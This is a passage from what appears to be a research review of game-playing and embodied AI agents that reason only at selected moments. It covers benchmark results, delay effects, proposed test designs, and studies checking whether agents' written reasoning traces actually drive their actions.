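*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths et al., 2025) tested vision-language models on ten games, mostly well-known titles from the 1990s. The models reasoned at every step, and by the time an action arrived, the game had often changed so much that the action no longer made sense. Giving a model more past frames and notes made it even slower.

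The benchmark also has a "Lite" version, which pauses three of the games while the model works. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.48% in live play and 1.6% in the paused version. This looks as if pausing tripled their performance, but both scores come from reaching the same checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through Kirby's Dream Land. The live score averages that result over ten games and the paused score over three:

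4.8% ÷ 10 = 0.48%, and 4.8% ÷ 3 = 1.6%

On the three games that appear in both versions, only GPT-4o scored higher in the paused version, because it reached the Kirby checkpoint there but missed it in live play. Each model played each game once. The Game Boy instructions also differed, allowing a sequence of button presses in live play but only one press at a time in the paused version.

Checkpoints are a coarse measure of progress. When Zhang and colleagues examined progress in more detail, they report, every model played considerably better with pauses. Delay therefore seems to hurt performance, but the headline scores don't measure how much.

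Pausing also left many problems unsolved. In The Legend of Zelda, every model identified the exit at the bottom of the room, but then kept pressing "down" regardless of where the character was standing. More time to reason doesn't help a model that has the right plan but can't translate it into the right movements.

*GameWorld* normally pauses its 34 browser games, but it also has a live version. The table compares the paused and live versions for a small and a large Qwen3-VL model. The paused figures are averages of ten runs of the whole benchmark.

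| Model and controls | Seconds per live step | Progress in live play | Progress with pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, keyboard and mouse | 2.4 | 33.0% | 30.9% |
| 235B, keyboard and mouse | 6.2 | 33.2% | 30.4% |
| 30B, named game actions | 3.4 | 32.9% | 30.7% |
| 235B, named game actions | 6.4 | 34.0% | 30.1% |

Both models made more progress in live play, but they also had more game time, so this isn't evidence that delay helped them. Each task allows 100 actions. When the game pauses while the model thinks, an action usually lasts 200 to 500 ms, so 100 actions take 20 to 50 seconds of game time. In live play, the game keeps running while the model thinks, so 100 actions take 4 to 11 minutes. *GameWorld* warns against comparing the two scores for this reason.

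In live play, the larger model took at least about twice as long per step but made slightly more progress. It led by only 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points, and scores in the repeated paused runs typically varied by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Better decisions may have made up for the slower responses, or the models may have been equally good. A clearer test would run one model at several artificial delays, with the same amount of game time at each.

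Even the faster model took 2.4 seconds per step, 12 times as long as Lumine's whole cycle. At that speed, acting directly and reasoning first are both too slow to counter a sudden attack, so switching between them would make little difference.

### Newer models and SIMA 2

Much of the evidence on stronger general-purpose models comes from games that pause while the model reasons. *GameWorld* tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash this way. Gemini 3 Flash did best of the three, averaging 41.9% progress, compared with 64.1% for a person new to the games who had the same number of actions. GTAGym also paused its game while GPT-6-Astra reasoned. These results show how well the models choose actions when they have time, but not whether they could choose them quickly enough for real-time play.

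An agent can use a strong model in live play by keeping the model's slow reasoning out of the fast control loop. The two game agents from November 2026 do this with their control programs and reflexes. The model's delay then slows changes in strategy but not individual key presses.

Google DeepMind took a different approach with *SIMA 2* (2025), an agent that plays many 3D games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. At each step, it can write private reasoning, talk to the user, act, or combine these, so it is a hybrid in the same broad sense as Lumine. Most of its training data comes from people playing games. Those recordings contain no reasoning, so a larger model, Gemini Pro, added thoughts and dialogue to a relatively small set of examples.

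To keep the delay down, the developers built SIMA 2 on Gemini Flash-Lite, which is generally less capable than Gemini Pro. A control deadline can therefore limit the quality of an agent's reasoning as well as its length, because it rules out the models that reason best. Training SIMA 2 to play also weakened its reasoning somewhat. It scored 15.4% lower than the original model on a mathematics benchmark and 19.5% lower on a science benchmark.

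The training was still essential. Without it, Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the game tasks that a program could score, and Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor and came close to that of experienced human players. The tasks had time limits, some as short as three seconds, and people often ran out of time too.

Combat remained a weak point. In Valheim, for example, an agent hunting a deer has to creep up from downwind and attack quickly. If the deer bolts, the agent has to chase it and make split-second decisions, which leaves little time to write out a thought.

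For tasks that need more planning, SIMA 2 can work with a separate Gemini Pro model. Every few steps, Gemini Pro reviews the recent video, gives SIMA 2 an instruction and writes a summary for its own next turn. In one demonstration, the two models followed a diagram to build a campfire, gathering wood and stone before choosing the campfire from a menu. An instruction that arrives a little late does no harm there, because the campfire will still require wood and stone. A late instruction would be much less useful during the deer hunt, because the deer may have changed direction by then.

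## Measuring whether selective reasoning improves play

Lumine has time to write a short trace now and then, but that doesn't show that the traces help it play. Two studies of hybrid game agents compared play with and without written reasoning. Tan and colleagues used a long story mission in Genshin Impact, and the Game-TARS developers used four games. Reasoning helped in most comparisons, but neither study shows how much of the benefit came from reasoning at the right moments.

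### Lumine with and without reasoning

Tan and colleagues divided the opening act of the story, about an hour of play, into five subtasks. They ran each of four versions of Lumine three times on each subtask, with the game running in real time. The versions without reasoning came from the earlier round of training on written instructions. These versions kept the instruction to complete the main storyline throughout, while the versions with reasoning replaced it with their own reasoning traces. The table shows how many of the three runs succeeded.

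| Version | Reach the city | Dragon attack | Falcon temple | Wolf temple | Lion temple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame only, no reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 15 |
| Current frame only, with reasoning | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 of 15 |
| Recent frames, no reasoning | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 of 15 |
| Recent frames, with reasoning | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 14 of 15 |

Reasoning added seven successes when Lumine received only the current frame and four when it also received recent frames. Recent frames helped at least as much as reasoning, adding nine successes when Lumine did not reason.

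Tan and colleagues report that the versions without reasoning often got distracted by a puzzle or an enemy, lost track of the mission and wandered off. The versions with reasoning could set a suitable goal again. The full version failed in only one run, when it fell off a platform.

With only fifteen runs per version, chance could easily explain the gap between 14 successes and 10. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided probability of about 0.17 for a difference at least that large if reasoning had no effect. For 8 successes against 1, the probability is about 0.014. If the true success rates were 14 in 15 and 10 in 15, Tan and colleagues would have needed about 40 runs of each version for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

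Based on the two comparisons, the versions with reasoning are probably better at this mission. The cause is less clear, because those versions also had extra training on 15 hours of annotated recordings of people playing the same mission. The recordings include idle moments, which were scarce in Lumine's earlier training data, so the extra training may have taught it when to wait as well as when to reason.

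A little extra training can greatly improve play even without reasoning. Yang, He and colleagues trained a small model on 1,024 positions from the number puzzle 2048 in *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026). With its thinking mode off, the model's average progress across 34 browser games rose from 13.3% to 36.9%. A fair control for Lumine would therefore be a model trained on the same 15 hours of play with the thoughts removed.

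Of the two versions that keep recent frames, only the one that writes traces also clears its old frames regularly, which helps it on long tasks. This difference can't explain the gap between the versions that see only the current frame, since they have no old frames to clear.

None of the four versions reasons at every step, so the results can't show that selective reasoning is better than constant reasoning. Lumine's timings do suggest, however, that constant reasoning would be too slow.

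The full version of Lumine finished the opening act in 56 minutes, compared with an average of 78 minutes for new players and 53 for experts, who had played that part of the story within the previous week. It finished the next two acts in 4.7 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for experts. It was therefore about 6% slower than experts on the act in its reasoning data and 31% slower on the acts outside it.

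Some of that drop probably comes from gaps in the reasoning data. Lumine rarely used fast travel and didn't restore its characters' health, and Tan and colleagues note that the annotated first hour of play contains few or no examples of either. Lumine also stopped to solve puzzles and open chests. In Wuthering Waves, a similar game it wasn't trained on, Lumine finished two missions in 107 minutes, compared with 101 minutes for new players. Tan and colleagues didn't time a version without reasoning on any of these missions, so the times don't show how much reasoning contributed.

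### Three thinking modes in Game-TARS

*Game-TARS* compares no reasoning, reasoning at every step and sparse reasoning.

| Mode | Minecraft success | Doom reward | Race time (lower is better) | 2048 score | Average tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 55% | **13.2** | 12.4 s | 445 | 22 |
| Every step | 45% | 7.2 | 11.3 s | **986** | 68 |
| Sparse | **63%** | 11.5 | **9.3 s** | 924 | 37 |

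Sparse reasoning performs best in two of the four games, Minecraft and Race, and second best in the other two, so it is the best choice for a single agent that has to play all four. For an agent that only plays Doom, turning reasoning off works better.

The text accompanying the table gives 986 as the average number of tokens per step in the game 2048. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the table lists 986 as the score and the text later gives sparse reasoning's 924 in points.

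The token counts give a rough idea of how often the sparse agent reasons. Constant reasoning adds 46 tokens per step and sparse reasoning adds 15, so if the thoughts are equally long, the sparse agent reasons at about a third of its steps. *Game-TARS* reports that the agent reasons at every move in 2048. If the average gives each game equal weight, the agent reasons at only about one step in ten in the other three games.

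Both agents reason at every move in the game 2048, so the gap between 986 and 924 can't come from how often they reason. The gap may be due to chance, and the table gives no margins of error. In its main tests of browser games, *Game-TARS* reports the best of at least five runs, which depends more on luck than an average does.

The Race result doesn't account for delay, because the developers paused their browser games while the model worked. Pausing makes little difference in 2048, which waits for the player, but a racing car would keep moving. At Lumine's speed of 3.1 ms per token, 15 extra tokens per step would take about 47 ms. With steps of 50 to 100 ms, the sparse agent would spend an extra four to nine seconds generating tokens during its 9.3-second run. In live play, late steering could easily erase its three-second lead.

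Constant reasoning did so badly in Doom partly because of the delay it caused. The agent also falsely believed it had already reached a goal, which would remain a problem even if the model wrote its thoughts instantly.

### What other studies found about frequency

The Game-TARS comparison may also be unfair to constant reasoning. The developers trained the model to think sparsely but forced it to think at every step in the constant mode. A model may do badly at a given reasoning frequency simply because it has had little training at it.

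*PilotRL* (2025) reports the opposite result. It tested a language model on BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds with written instructions. The model did best when it updated its plan at every step, and updating only every fifth step lowered its success rate by 15%. But the developers had trained it to update at every step, so this comparison also favoured the frequency used in training.

One way to avoid this bias is to use a model that hasn't been trained to plan at a particular frequency. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, prompted a language model to plan never, at every step, or at fixed intervals. They tested it on 100 random seeds in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, and another 100 in a search task. In both, planning at an intermediate frequency clearly beat never planning and planning at every step. The environments waited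 for the model, so delay can't explain why constant planning did worse. Paglieri and colleagues think frequent replanning makes an agent unstable, for instance by making it switch back and forth between subgoals.

Another solution is to train a separate model for each frequency or depth of reasoning. *Think Fast and Slow* (2026) does this for ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Each model learned one fixed depth of reasoning by imitation and was then trained further with reinforcement learning.

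| Reasoning | Success | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shallowest at every step | 76.5% | 357 |
| Deepest at every step | 86.5% | 4,641 |
| Free-form at every step | 81.5% | 4,069 |
| Depth chosen at each step | 92.5% | 1,739 |

This is stronger evidence for choosing when to think hard, because every model had been trained in its own way of reasoning. But the simulation is text-based and doesn't require quick reactions.

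Game studies from 2026 suggest that how often an agent should reason depends on how predictable the game is. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models on text versions of maze games. The models planned one, five or ten moves at a time, with thinking on or off. Thinking raised the win rate by about 36 percentage points on average. Planning more moves at once also raised the win rate and reduced the average time per move. Nothing in these mazes moves except the player, so a ten-move plan can't become outdated halfway through, as it often would in a game with enemies.

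Reasoning also helps some skills more than others. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), asking Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus to think before each action improved their perception and planning in simulated physical environments. But it lowered their success on tasks that needed precise movement, such as aligning with an object. In Game-TARS, reasoning similarly helped in 2048 but hurt in Doom.

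*Reason to Play* tests whether keeping old reasoning traces helps. Eight models learned unfamiliar games, with their earlier reasoning either kept in their records or removed. Solve rates ranged from 11% to 65% with the traces and from 13% to 31% without them. The weakest model must have improved without traces, since its 11% is below the lowest rate in the other condition, so the paper is wrong to call the result a uniform collapse. The best models still lost a lot, which suggests that a trace can be useful as memory after it has guided its first action.

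### A better test

A better test would compare six ways of controlling the same agent to separate the effects of reasoning at all, reasoning more often, and reasoning at the right time.

| Arm | When the agent reasons | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Never | At no step | The value of reasoning during play |
| Always | At every step | The harm done by delay and excess reasoning |
| Random | At random steps, as often as the learned switch | The value of reasoning regardless of timing |
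| Fixed interval | On a timer, as often as the learned switch | Whether a simple rule is enough |
| Learned switch | When the model chooses | The method under test |
| Hindsight switch | Where replays show that reasoning helps | How much a better switch could gain |

The random arm matters most for judging the switch. If the learned switch beats "never" but not "random", the agent benefits from fresh reasoning traces, but its choice of when to reason adds nothing. The navigation study by Wang and colleagues came close to this design, but its timers made the robot reason more often than its switch did, so both the amount and the timing of reasoning changed.

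That study also shows why one score isn't enough. The timer that was slightly better than the switch at following a person also led to more collisions (9.2% compared with 5.5%). A game study could record deaths and lost health as well as completed missions.

All six arms should have the same training data, including practice at many reasoning frequencies. In a useful example, Paglieri and colleagues collected 1,024 Crafter games from a larger model, varying how often it planned between games, from every second step to every twelfth. They trained one small model on the games with the plans and another on the same actions with the plans removed. The model trained with plans learned better from the games. A test of a game agent could include a similar action-only model as a seventh arm, to separate the benefit of training on thoughts from that of writing them during play.

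The game clock must run while the agent writes. Each arm should start from the same saved games and have the same amount of game time, not the same number of actions.

### Finding missed and needless traces

For the hindsight switch, the agent plays on from copies of the same saved game, half with a new reasoning trace and half without. If the copies with a trace did better on average, despite the time spent writing it, the switch would have the agent reason at that moment.

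Yang and colleagues compared actions using this kind of replay. They restored a saved position, tried each available action, and continued play four times after each one, for up to ten decisions. If the hindsight switch runs eight 20-second copies at each check, checking once a second during a ten-minute mission would take about 27 hours of game time, so researchers could do far fewer runs of this arm.

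To reduce the cost, they could skip moments when mistakes are harmless. *Apprentice* has a measure for this. At each step, a program repeats a bad action for several steps and then lets an expert program take over. The *slack* is the largest number of consecutive bad actions from which the expert can still recover, and the step's criticality is:

criticality = 1 / (1 + slack)

If the game survives four bad actions but not five, criticality is 1/5, or 0.2. If it survives none, criticality is 1. Apprentice gave critical steps more weight in training, and its success rate fell from 57.8% to 40.6% when the developers removed this weighting.

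However, a critical step doesn't always call for reasoning. An agent about to hit an obstacle, for example, may only need to press "jump" on time. The measure could also miss mistakes that don't end the game, such as a wrong turn in a story mission that may waste ten minutes.

The same replays can identify two kinds of error by the switch. A *missed trace* is a moment when the agent acted directly but would have done better by reasoning first. A *needless trace* is one that did no better than acting directly. Paglieri and colleagues give a formula for the benefit of a new plan:

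planning advantage = expected future reward with the new plan − expected future reward with the old plan

They compare this with the tokens and delay that planning adds, and with its risk of instability. Their games paused, so delay carried no penalty. In a live replay, delay affects the result directly and needs no separate estimate.

Researchers can look for needless reasoning traces using less compute than full replays require. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) repeatedly generates actions from an agent's existing reasoning to measure how far that reasoning can support later steps. A game study could generate actions from the old trace and then from the new one. If the agent chooses the same actions either way, the new trace made no immediate difference. It could still help later by preserving a fact that would otherwise be lost from the agent's record, so researchers should check some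 of these cases with full replays.

Steps where the agent should have reasoned but didn't are easy to overlook because they are mixed in with the many other steps that have no reasoning text. Researchers should therefore sample steps with and without reasoning traces separately, then adjust the totals for how common each kind is.

### An invented result

Suppose researchers run this test on a ten-minute mission, with 400 runs for each arm except the hindsight switch, which gets 50. The agent takes five steps a second, and the learned switch triggers reasoning at 4% of them. Replays show 20 moments per run when a new trace would help, and a trace counts as on time if it comes within one second. All the numbers below are invented, and the trace counts are averages per run.

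| Arm | Success | Traces | Missed | Needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52% | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Always | 45% | 2,400 | 0 | 2,380 |
| Random | 60% | 120 | 16 | 116 |
| Fixed interval | 62% | 120 | 16 | 116 |
| Learned switch | 71% | 120 | 7 | 107 |
| Hindsight switch | 84% | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The "always" arm writes only 2,400 traces because each one slows it down, leaving time for about four steps a second.

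The learned switch beats never reasoning by 19 percentage points. Reasoning at random times gains 8 points, so the other 11 come from better timing. The 95% margin of error on those 11 points is about ±6.5 points, so the switch seems to choose better than chance. With only 15 runs per arm, as in Lumine's test, the margin would be about ±34 points, too large to distinguish an 11-point gain from chance.

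If the random arm had scored 70%, the learned switch would still look impressive compared with never reasoning, but we would have no good evidence that it chose its moments well. Lumine's comparison can't distinguish between these two outcomes.

Of the 120 traces the switch triggered, 107 were needless. If each takes 0.12 seconds, as in Lumine, they add only about 13 seconds over the whole mission. The seven missed traces may do more harm, so the developers should first try to reduce those, even if the agent then writes more needless traces.

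The gap between 71% and 84% suggests that a better switch could help, although 50 runs give only a rough estimate. Even with perfect timing, the agent fails 16% of the time, and improving the switch won't fix those failures.

### Separating perception, memory and decision failures

Before blaming or crediting the switch, researchers need to know whether the agent saw the scene correctly, remembered the right facts and chose well from them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, examined these abilities separately in an agent that plays Pac-Man. A surrounding program suggests routes, a vision-language model picks one, and the program moves the character. The study doesn't test a switch, because the model picks a route without writing a reasoning trace and the game pauses while it decides, but its method would also work for an agent that has one.

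A small perception error can persist in memory. In one case, the model placed Pac-Man one cell too far to the right, inside a wall. The program treated any cell containing Pac-Man as open, so it changed the wall to floor in its stored map. The next reading of Pac-Man's position was correct, but the map still showed floor where the wall was. A later reasoning trace based on that map could be logical and still send Pac-Man into the wall.

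In another test, the researchers looked at 431 positions from four full games. The agent had the correct location for Pac-Man and the correct set of remaining pellets in every one, but in 292 positions its safety check rejected every move it tested, often because it didn't know which way the ghosts were heading. When the researchers supplied the true directions, the number fell to 92. Supplying more precise ghost positions instead of the directions made no difference.

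More thinking may not have solved this problem. In a small probe, the model looked at two consecutive screenshots and had to name each ghost's direction. It answered "up" in all 21 cases that had a clear, scorable answer, and was right in two. Subtracting each ghost's old position from its new one gave the right direction in 23 of 27 cases. These tests changed the inputs at recorded positions without replaying the games, so they don't show how many more games the agent would have won.

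The program surrounding the model can also make a large difference. Wang, Wang and colleagues left the model unchanged but improved the program's safety checks and made it follow a chosen route until the route was complete or unsafe, instead of recalculating it after every move. These changes raised the number of completed games from 40 to 62 out of 64 with three extra lives, and from 7 to 27 with none.

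Following the chosen route helped mainly when the safety checks were good. With no extra lives, it raised completions from 18 to 27 under the improved checks, but only from 7 to 9 under the basic ones. Similarly, a hybrid agent may benefit from keeping its plan for longer only if it can recognize when to abandon the plan. Researchers who add a switch and better safety checks together can't credit the switch with the whole improvement.

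Researchers could find the cause of a hybrid agent's failure by reloading the game from just before the failure and changing one thing at a time.

| Change that prevents the failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A correct description of the current screen | Perception |
| A correct note about something that happened earlier | Memory |
| A forced trace, with no new information | The switch |
| A correct plan, when the agent's own trace doesn't help | Reasoning |
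| The correct key presses, when a correct plan doesn't help | Control |

Each change needs several replays, because an agent that samples its actions may succeed on a single replay by luck. More than one change may also prevent the same failure. For example, either a note that the direct path is blocked or a fresh look at the wall might be enough.

A failure counts clearly against the switch only if forcing a reasoning trace prevents it. Lumine's two hours of wandering in Liyue probably wouldn't qualify, because its timer kept forcing new traces and they didn't help. Replaying the run from the failed click, with a note that quest tracking was still off, would test whether Lumine wandered because it misread the menu.

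## Testing whether the written reasoning drives the action

An agent that plays better with reasoning traces may be following the plans it writes, or it may only have benefited from its training. To find out which, researchers have to change the written reasoning and see whether the agent's actions change.

### Three claims about a trace

Three different claims are easy to confuse:

- The trace improves play.
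- Changing the trace changes the action.
- The trace reflects how the agent chose the action.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning *functional* if it improves performance and *faithful* if it reflects the process behind the action. Reasoning can have either property without the other. Researchers test the separate question of whether the written reasoning affects the action at all with a *trace intervention*, in which they change the written reasoning, keep the other inputs the same and measure the change in the action.

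Suppose a game agent reaches a fork, writes "The left path is shorter, so I'll go left", and goes left. Writing this down may improve play by committing the agent to one path, even if both are equally long. Changing "left" to "right" in the written reasoning may send the agent right, even if it originally chose left because most players in its training data did. If the agent did choose the path for its length, the reasoning is faithful, but it won't help when the path is a dead end.

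Agreement between the trace and the action is also weak evidence that the trace drives the action. Foutter and colleagues point out that a faithful trace has to fit the action, but an agent can also work out the action separately and write a trace that happens to fit. The trace and the action will often agree because both are based on the same image.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that ORION, a driving model, does something like this. It answers three questions about the scene before it drives. In a simulator, its stated intention matched its driving for 74% to 100% of the last 20 metres before a hazard, depending on the scenario. For another driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, the figure fell as low as 13%. On this measure, ORION's text looks far more trustworthy than Alpamayo's.

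ORION's driving depended on the text of its reasoning trace but not on what the text meant. Nguyen and colleagues took a trace that had made ORION brake and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. On average, this shortened the distance ORION planned to cover by 0.44 metres. The same trace with its words shuffled shortened the distance by 0.43 metres, and replacing the trace with the word "depicts", repeated over and over, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

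Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the inserted text. It planned to cover less ground when the text mentioned a pedestrian or a stopped car, and more when the text mentioned accelerating. With the stopped-car text in place throughout a drive, it was 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Reinserting the model's own trace through the same software changed nothing in single-step tests, so the procedure didn't cause these effects. Nguyen and colleagues treat the figures as upper limits because Alpamayo learned from real roads, and the simulator's unfamiliar look may have made it rely more on text.

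### Replacing a driving model's trace

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) intervened on a model from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. One of the model's tasks is to find the way through an underground car park, for example to the exit. It describes the signs and arrows it sees, reasons about them, and gives a decision such as "turn right". The score is F1, which is high only if the model is usually right when it gives a decision and also finds most of the cases where that decision is correct.

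The researchers replaced the model's written reasoning with the same text in every scene. The text described a right-turn exit sign and concluded that the car should turn right. F1 fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. When they instead kept the model's own description of the scene and reversed only the direction words, such as "turn left" to "turn right", F1 was 16.80%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning and isn't merely matching words. The results show that the conclusion matters, but they don't rule out copying, because the altered trace in both tests ended with a wrong decision in plain words that the model only had to repeat. A better test of the reasoning would change the evidence in the trace and leave out the final decision.

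The model's other task was to plot a path to a target, such as a parked car. The text affected the exact path much less than it affected which way the model turned. Replacing the text with a fixed wrong trace raised the average error from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. Reversing the directions in the text raised it to 1.88 metres, although some of these traces had no direction words to reverse.

A game agent would probably divide the work between the trace and the frame in a similar way. The trace can name the chest to open, but the agent has to work out the 92-unit turn towards it from the frame. This is a problem for Foutter and colleagues' strictest standard of faithfulness, under which the frame affects the action only through the trace, because a 37-token trace can't contain everything needed to aim a camera. For games, it makes more sense to test whether the trace determines the goal or the route.

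### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

If a wrong trace can do so much damage, choosing the action before writing anything might be safer. Lin and colleagues call this *decide-then-explain*. They trained the driving model on the same examples with the order reversed, so that it produced the decision first and the explanation couldn't affect it.

They also measured how much the decision relied on the picture and on the text:

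visual contribution = log p(correct decision | image, prompt) − log p(correct decision | black image, prompt)

reasoning contribution = log p(correct decision | image, prompt, trace) − log p(correct decision | image, prompt, blanked-out trace)

A positive number means the picture or the trace makes the correct decision more likely. With natural logarithms, a contribution of 1.81 means that, on a typical example, the trace made the correct decision about six times as likely.

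| Training | Order during the test | F1 | Visual contribution | Reasoning contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traces | Decision only | 73.49% | – | – |
| Think, then act | Think first | 72.14% | 0.25 | 1.81 |
| Decide, then explain | Decide first | 74.50% | 1.27 | 0 |
| Half of each | Think first | 71.71% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Half of each | Decide first | 74.04% | 1.85 | 0 |

The zeros are expected, because text that hasn't been written yet can't affect the decision. Thinking first gave the lowest scores even though the trace strongly influenced the decision, so a trace can drive the action without improving it.

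Lin and colleagues compared three training stages of the same model and found that thinking first helped only at the earliest. It raised F1 from 63.73% to 68.89% at that stage, but lowered it by 1.27 percentage points after general training on driving and by 1.35 points after further training on traffic signs. They suggest that a weak model needs the text to organise what it sees, while a strong one can already decide from the picture, so writing the text adds another chance of error.

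At least part of the harm came from badly written reasoning. The original traces mentioned an average of 4.2 irrelevant details each, and 85% included a generic safety reminder. Shorter traces that kept only the relevant evidence raised the strongest model's F1 to 73.85%, slightly above that of the model without traces. For plotting paths, thinking first with the shorter traces gave an average error of 1.74 metres, compared with 1.80 metres for deciding first with the original ones.

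Lin and colleagues concede that their main comparison has a confound, because the think-first and decide-first models differ in training as well as in writing order, and either could explain the difference in their scores. The half-and-half model helps separate the two because it uses the same weights in both orders, and it scored 2.33 points higher when it decided first. They also describe a more direct test, in which a model trained only to think first has to decide first, but they report no scores for it.

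When the half-and-half model thought first, its reasoning contribution was only 0.31, compared with 1.81 for the model that had always thought first. Practice at deciding without a trace seems to have made it rely less on the trace when it had one. The same may be true of hybrid agents such as Lumine, which also practises mostly on steps without a new trace. The comparison is imperfect because an earlier trace is still in Lumine's input at those steps, but it is a reason to measure how much Lumine depends on its traces instead of assuming that it does.

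Training on reasoning traces helped even when the model wrote its reasoning after choosing an action. This decide-first model beat the one with no traces by about one point. In simulated robot manipulation, a model without traces succeeded in 62.0% of attempts, one that reasoned first in 67.1%, and one that decided first in 69.2%. Mazzaglia and colleagues similarly found that robots benefited from training on reasoning they didn't write out when acting. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) also argues that reasoning helps robots mainly by shaping what they learn, provided that the annotations are reliable and relevant to the action.

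A game agent that chose its action before writing its reasoning would avoid the pause before the first key press. The reasoning couldn't influence that action, but it could guide later steps because it stays in the agent's record. This order would suit an ambush, where the agent could dodge and then write a new plan. It would work poorly at a fork in the path, where the agent would turn before working out where to go.

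### A correct trace against a wrong instruction

The driving experiment introduced errors into a reasoning trace and measured how much performance fell. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether a correct trace could repair behaviour. It used DeepThinkVLA, a robot model that writes a trace before each set of ten actions, on LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

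All ten tasks share the same scene, with the same stove, cabinet, bowl and other objects, so the robot can't tell from the picture whether to turn on the stove or put the bowl on a plate. Only the text identifies the goal. To make a text wrong, the researchers replaced the names of objects, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They compared four conditions, with 600 attempts in each.

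| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Written by the model from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the two conditions with a wrong instruction, the robot saw the same scenes and received the same instruction. Supplying a correct trace raised success by 47.8 percentage points, with gains on all ten tasks. If the trace had only repeated what was visible in the picture, replacing it would have made no difference. Wrong text in a trace can also misdirect the robot.

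The repair was incomplete, leaving success 38.0 points below the clean runs, whereas Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. The robot was still reading a wrong instruction, and the conflict between the two texts may have caused further failures. The size of the repair varied by task, from 10 points for putting a wine bottle on a rack to almost 87 for turning on the stove.

Trinh and colleagues list several effects their design can't separate. The replacement both removed a wrong trace and supplied a correct one, and testing an empty trace would show how much each change contributed. Their software also added an extra pair of markers around each inserted trace. They found that the markers barely changed one action in one state, but they didn't measure the effect on whole tasks.

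The result shows that text in the trace can set the robot's goal. It is also limited as evidence about reasoning, because the robot didn't have to work anything out. The correct trace named the right object, which the model had read in the correct instruction, so the trace in effect passed on an instruction that the robot had otherwise lost.

A trace nonetheless has a similar role in Lumine, where Tan and colleagues use the latest trace in place of the instruction. If Lumine behaves like this robot, a trace that names the wrong destination could send it there even when there are several sensible places to go in the scene.

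### The same robot with meaningless text

Another study of DeepThinkVLA seems to contradict this. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the instruction correct and changed only the reasoning trace, using the same 100 attempts each time. The robot faced unfamiliar lighting, textures and distracting objects.

| Trace | Success | Gripper commands that changed |
|---|---|---|
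| The model's own | 86% | – |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Wrong about what the gripper holds | 87% | 26.7% |
| Wrong about which object | 87% | 25.8% |
| Wrong about positions | 88% | 24.2% |
| Wrong about what to do next | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant, but with 100 attempts, an effect of up to about 10 percentage points could go undetected. Changing or removing the text still altered roughly a fifth to a quarter of the robot's gripper commands, but not in the direction the text indicated. Reversing the next action in the text, for example from "grasp" to "release", changed slightly fewer commands than replacing the text with gibberish did.

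In a larger test of 1,509 attempts, a separate model steered DeepThinkVLA towards more accurate reasoning traces as it wrote them. The share of correct statements about what the gripper was holding rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the success rate barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%. The steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

A trace seems to matter most when it contains information the agent can't get elsewhere, which helps reconcile the two studies. Trinh and colleagues made the trace the only input that identified the goal. Karnik and colleagues left the correct instruction in place, so the robot could ignore the trace and still get the task from the instruction. In earlier runs, Trinh and colleagues had also found that wrong traces did the most harm in LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't determine the goal.

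Where a game agent is tested can affect whether its reasoning trace appears useful. If a quest marker is straight ahead, the agent may be able to choose its action from the frame alone, so the trace may appear useless. But when the agent has to walk away from the marker to get around a wall, the trace may be the only record of why it is doing so.

Karnik and colleagues applied the same kind of steering to Alpamayo 1.5, the driving model whose plans had responded to the meaning of its traces. The share of correct traces rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On the 300 drives where the original model had strayed furthest from the recorded route, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. In one scene, the model had planned to drive on because the light for traffic going straight was green. The corrected trace included the yellow arrow for the car's own left turn, and the model planned to stop. Better reasoning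 therefore led to better driving in this model. Karnik and colleagues recommend measuring separately whether a trace can be corrected and whether the correction changes behaviour.

The difference between the two models may come from training. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1.5 with reinforcement learning to make its actions match its reasoning. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, it responded to inserted text three to five times as strongly as the previous version did. But version 1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data, so the extra reinforcement learning may explain only part of that increase. DeepThinkVLA was also trained with reinforcement learning, and its actions still didn't follow its text reliably.

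### Transplanted reasoning in text worlds

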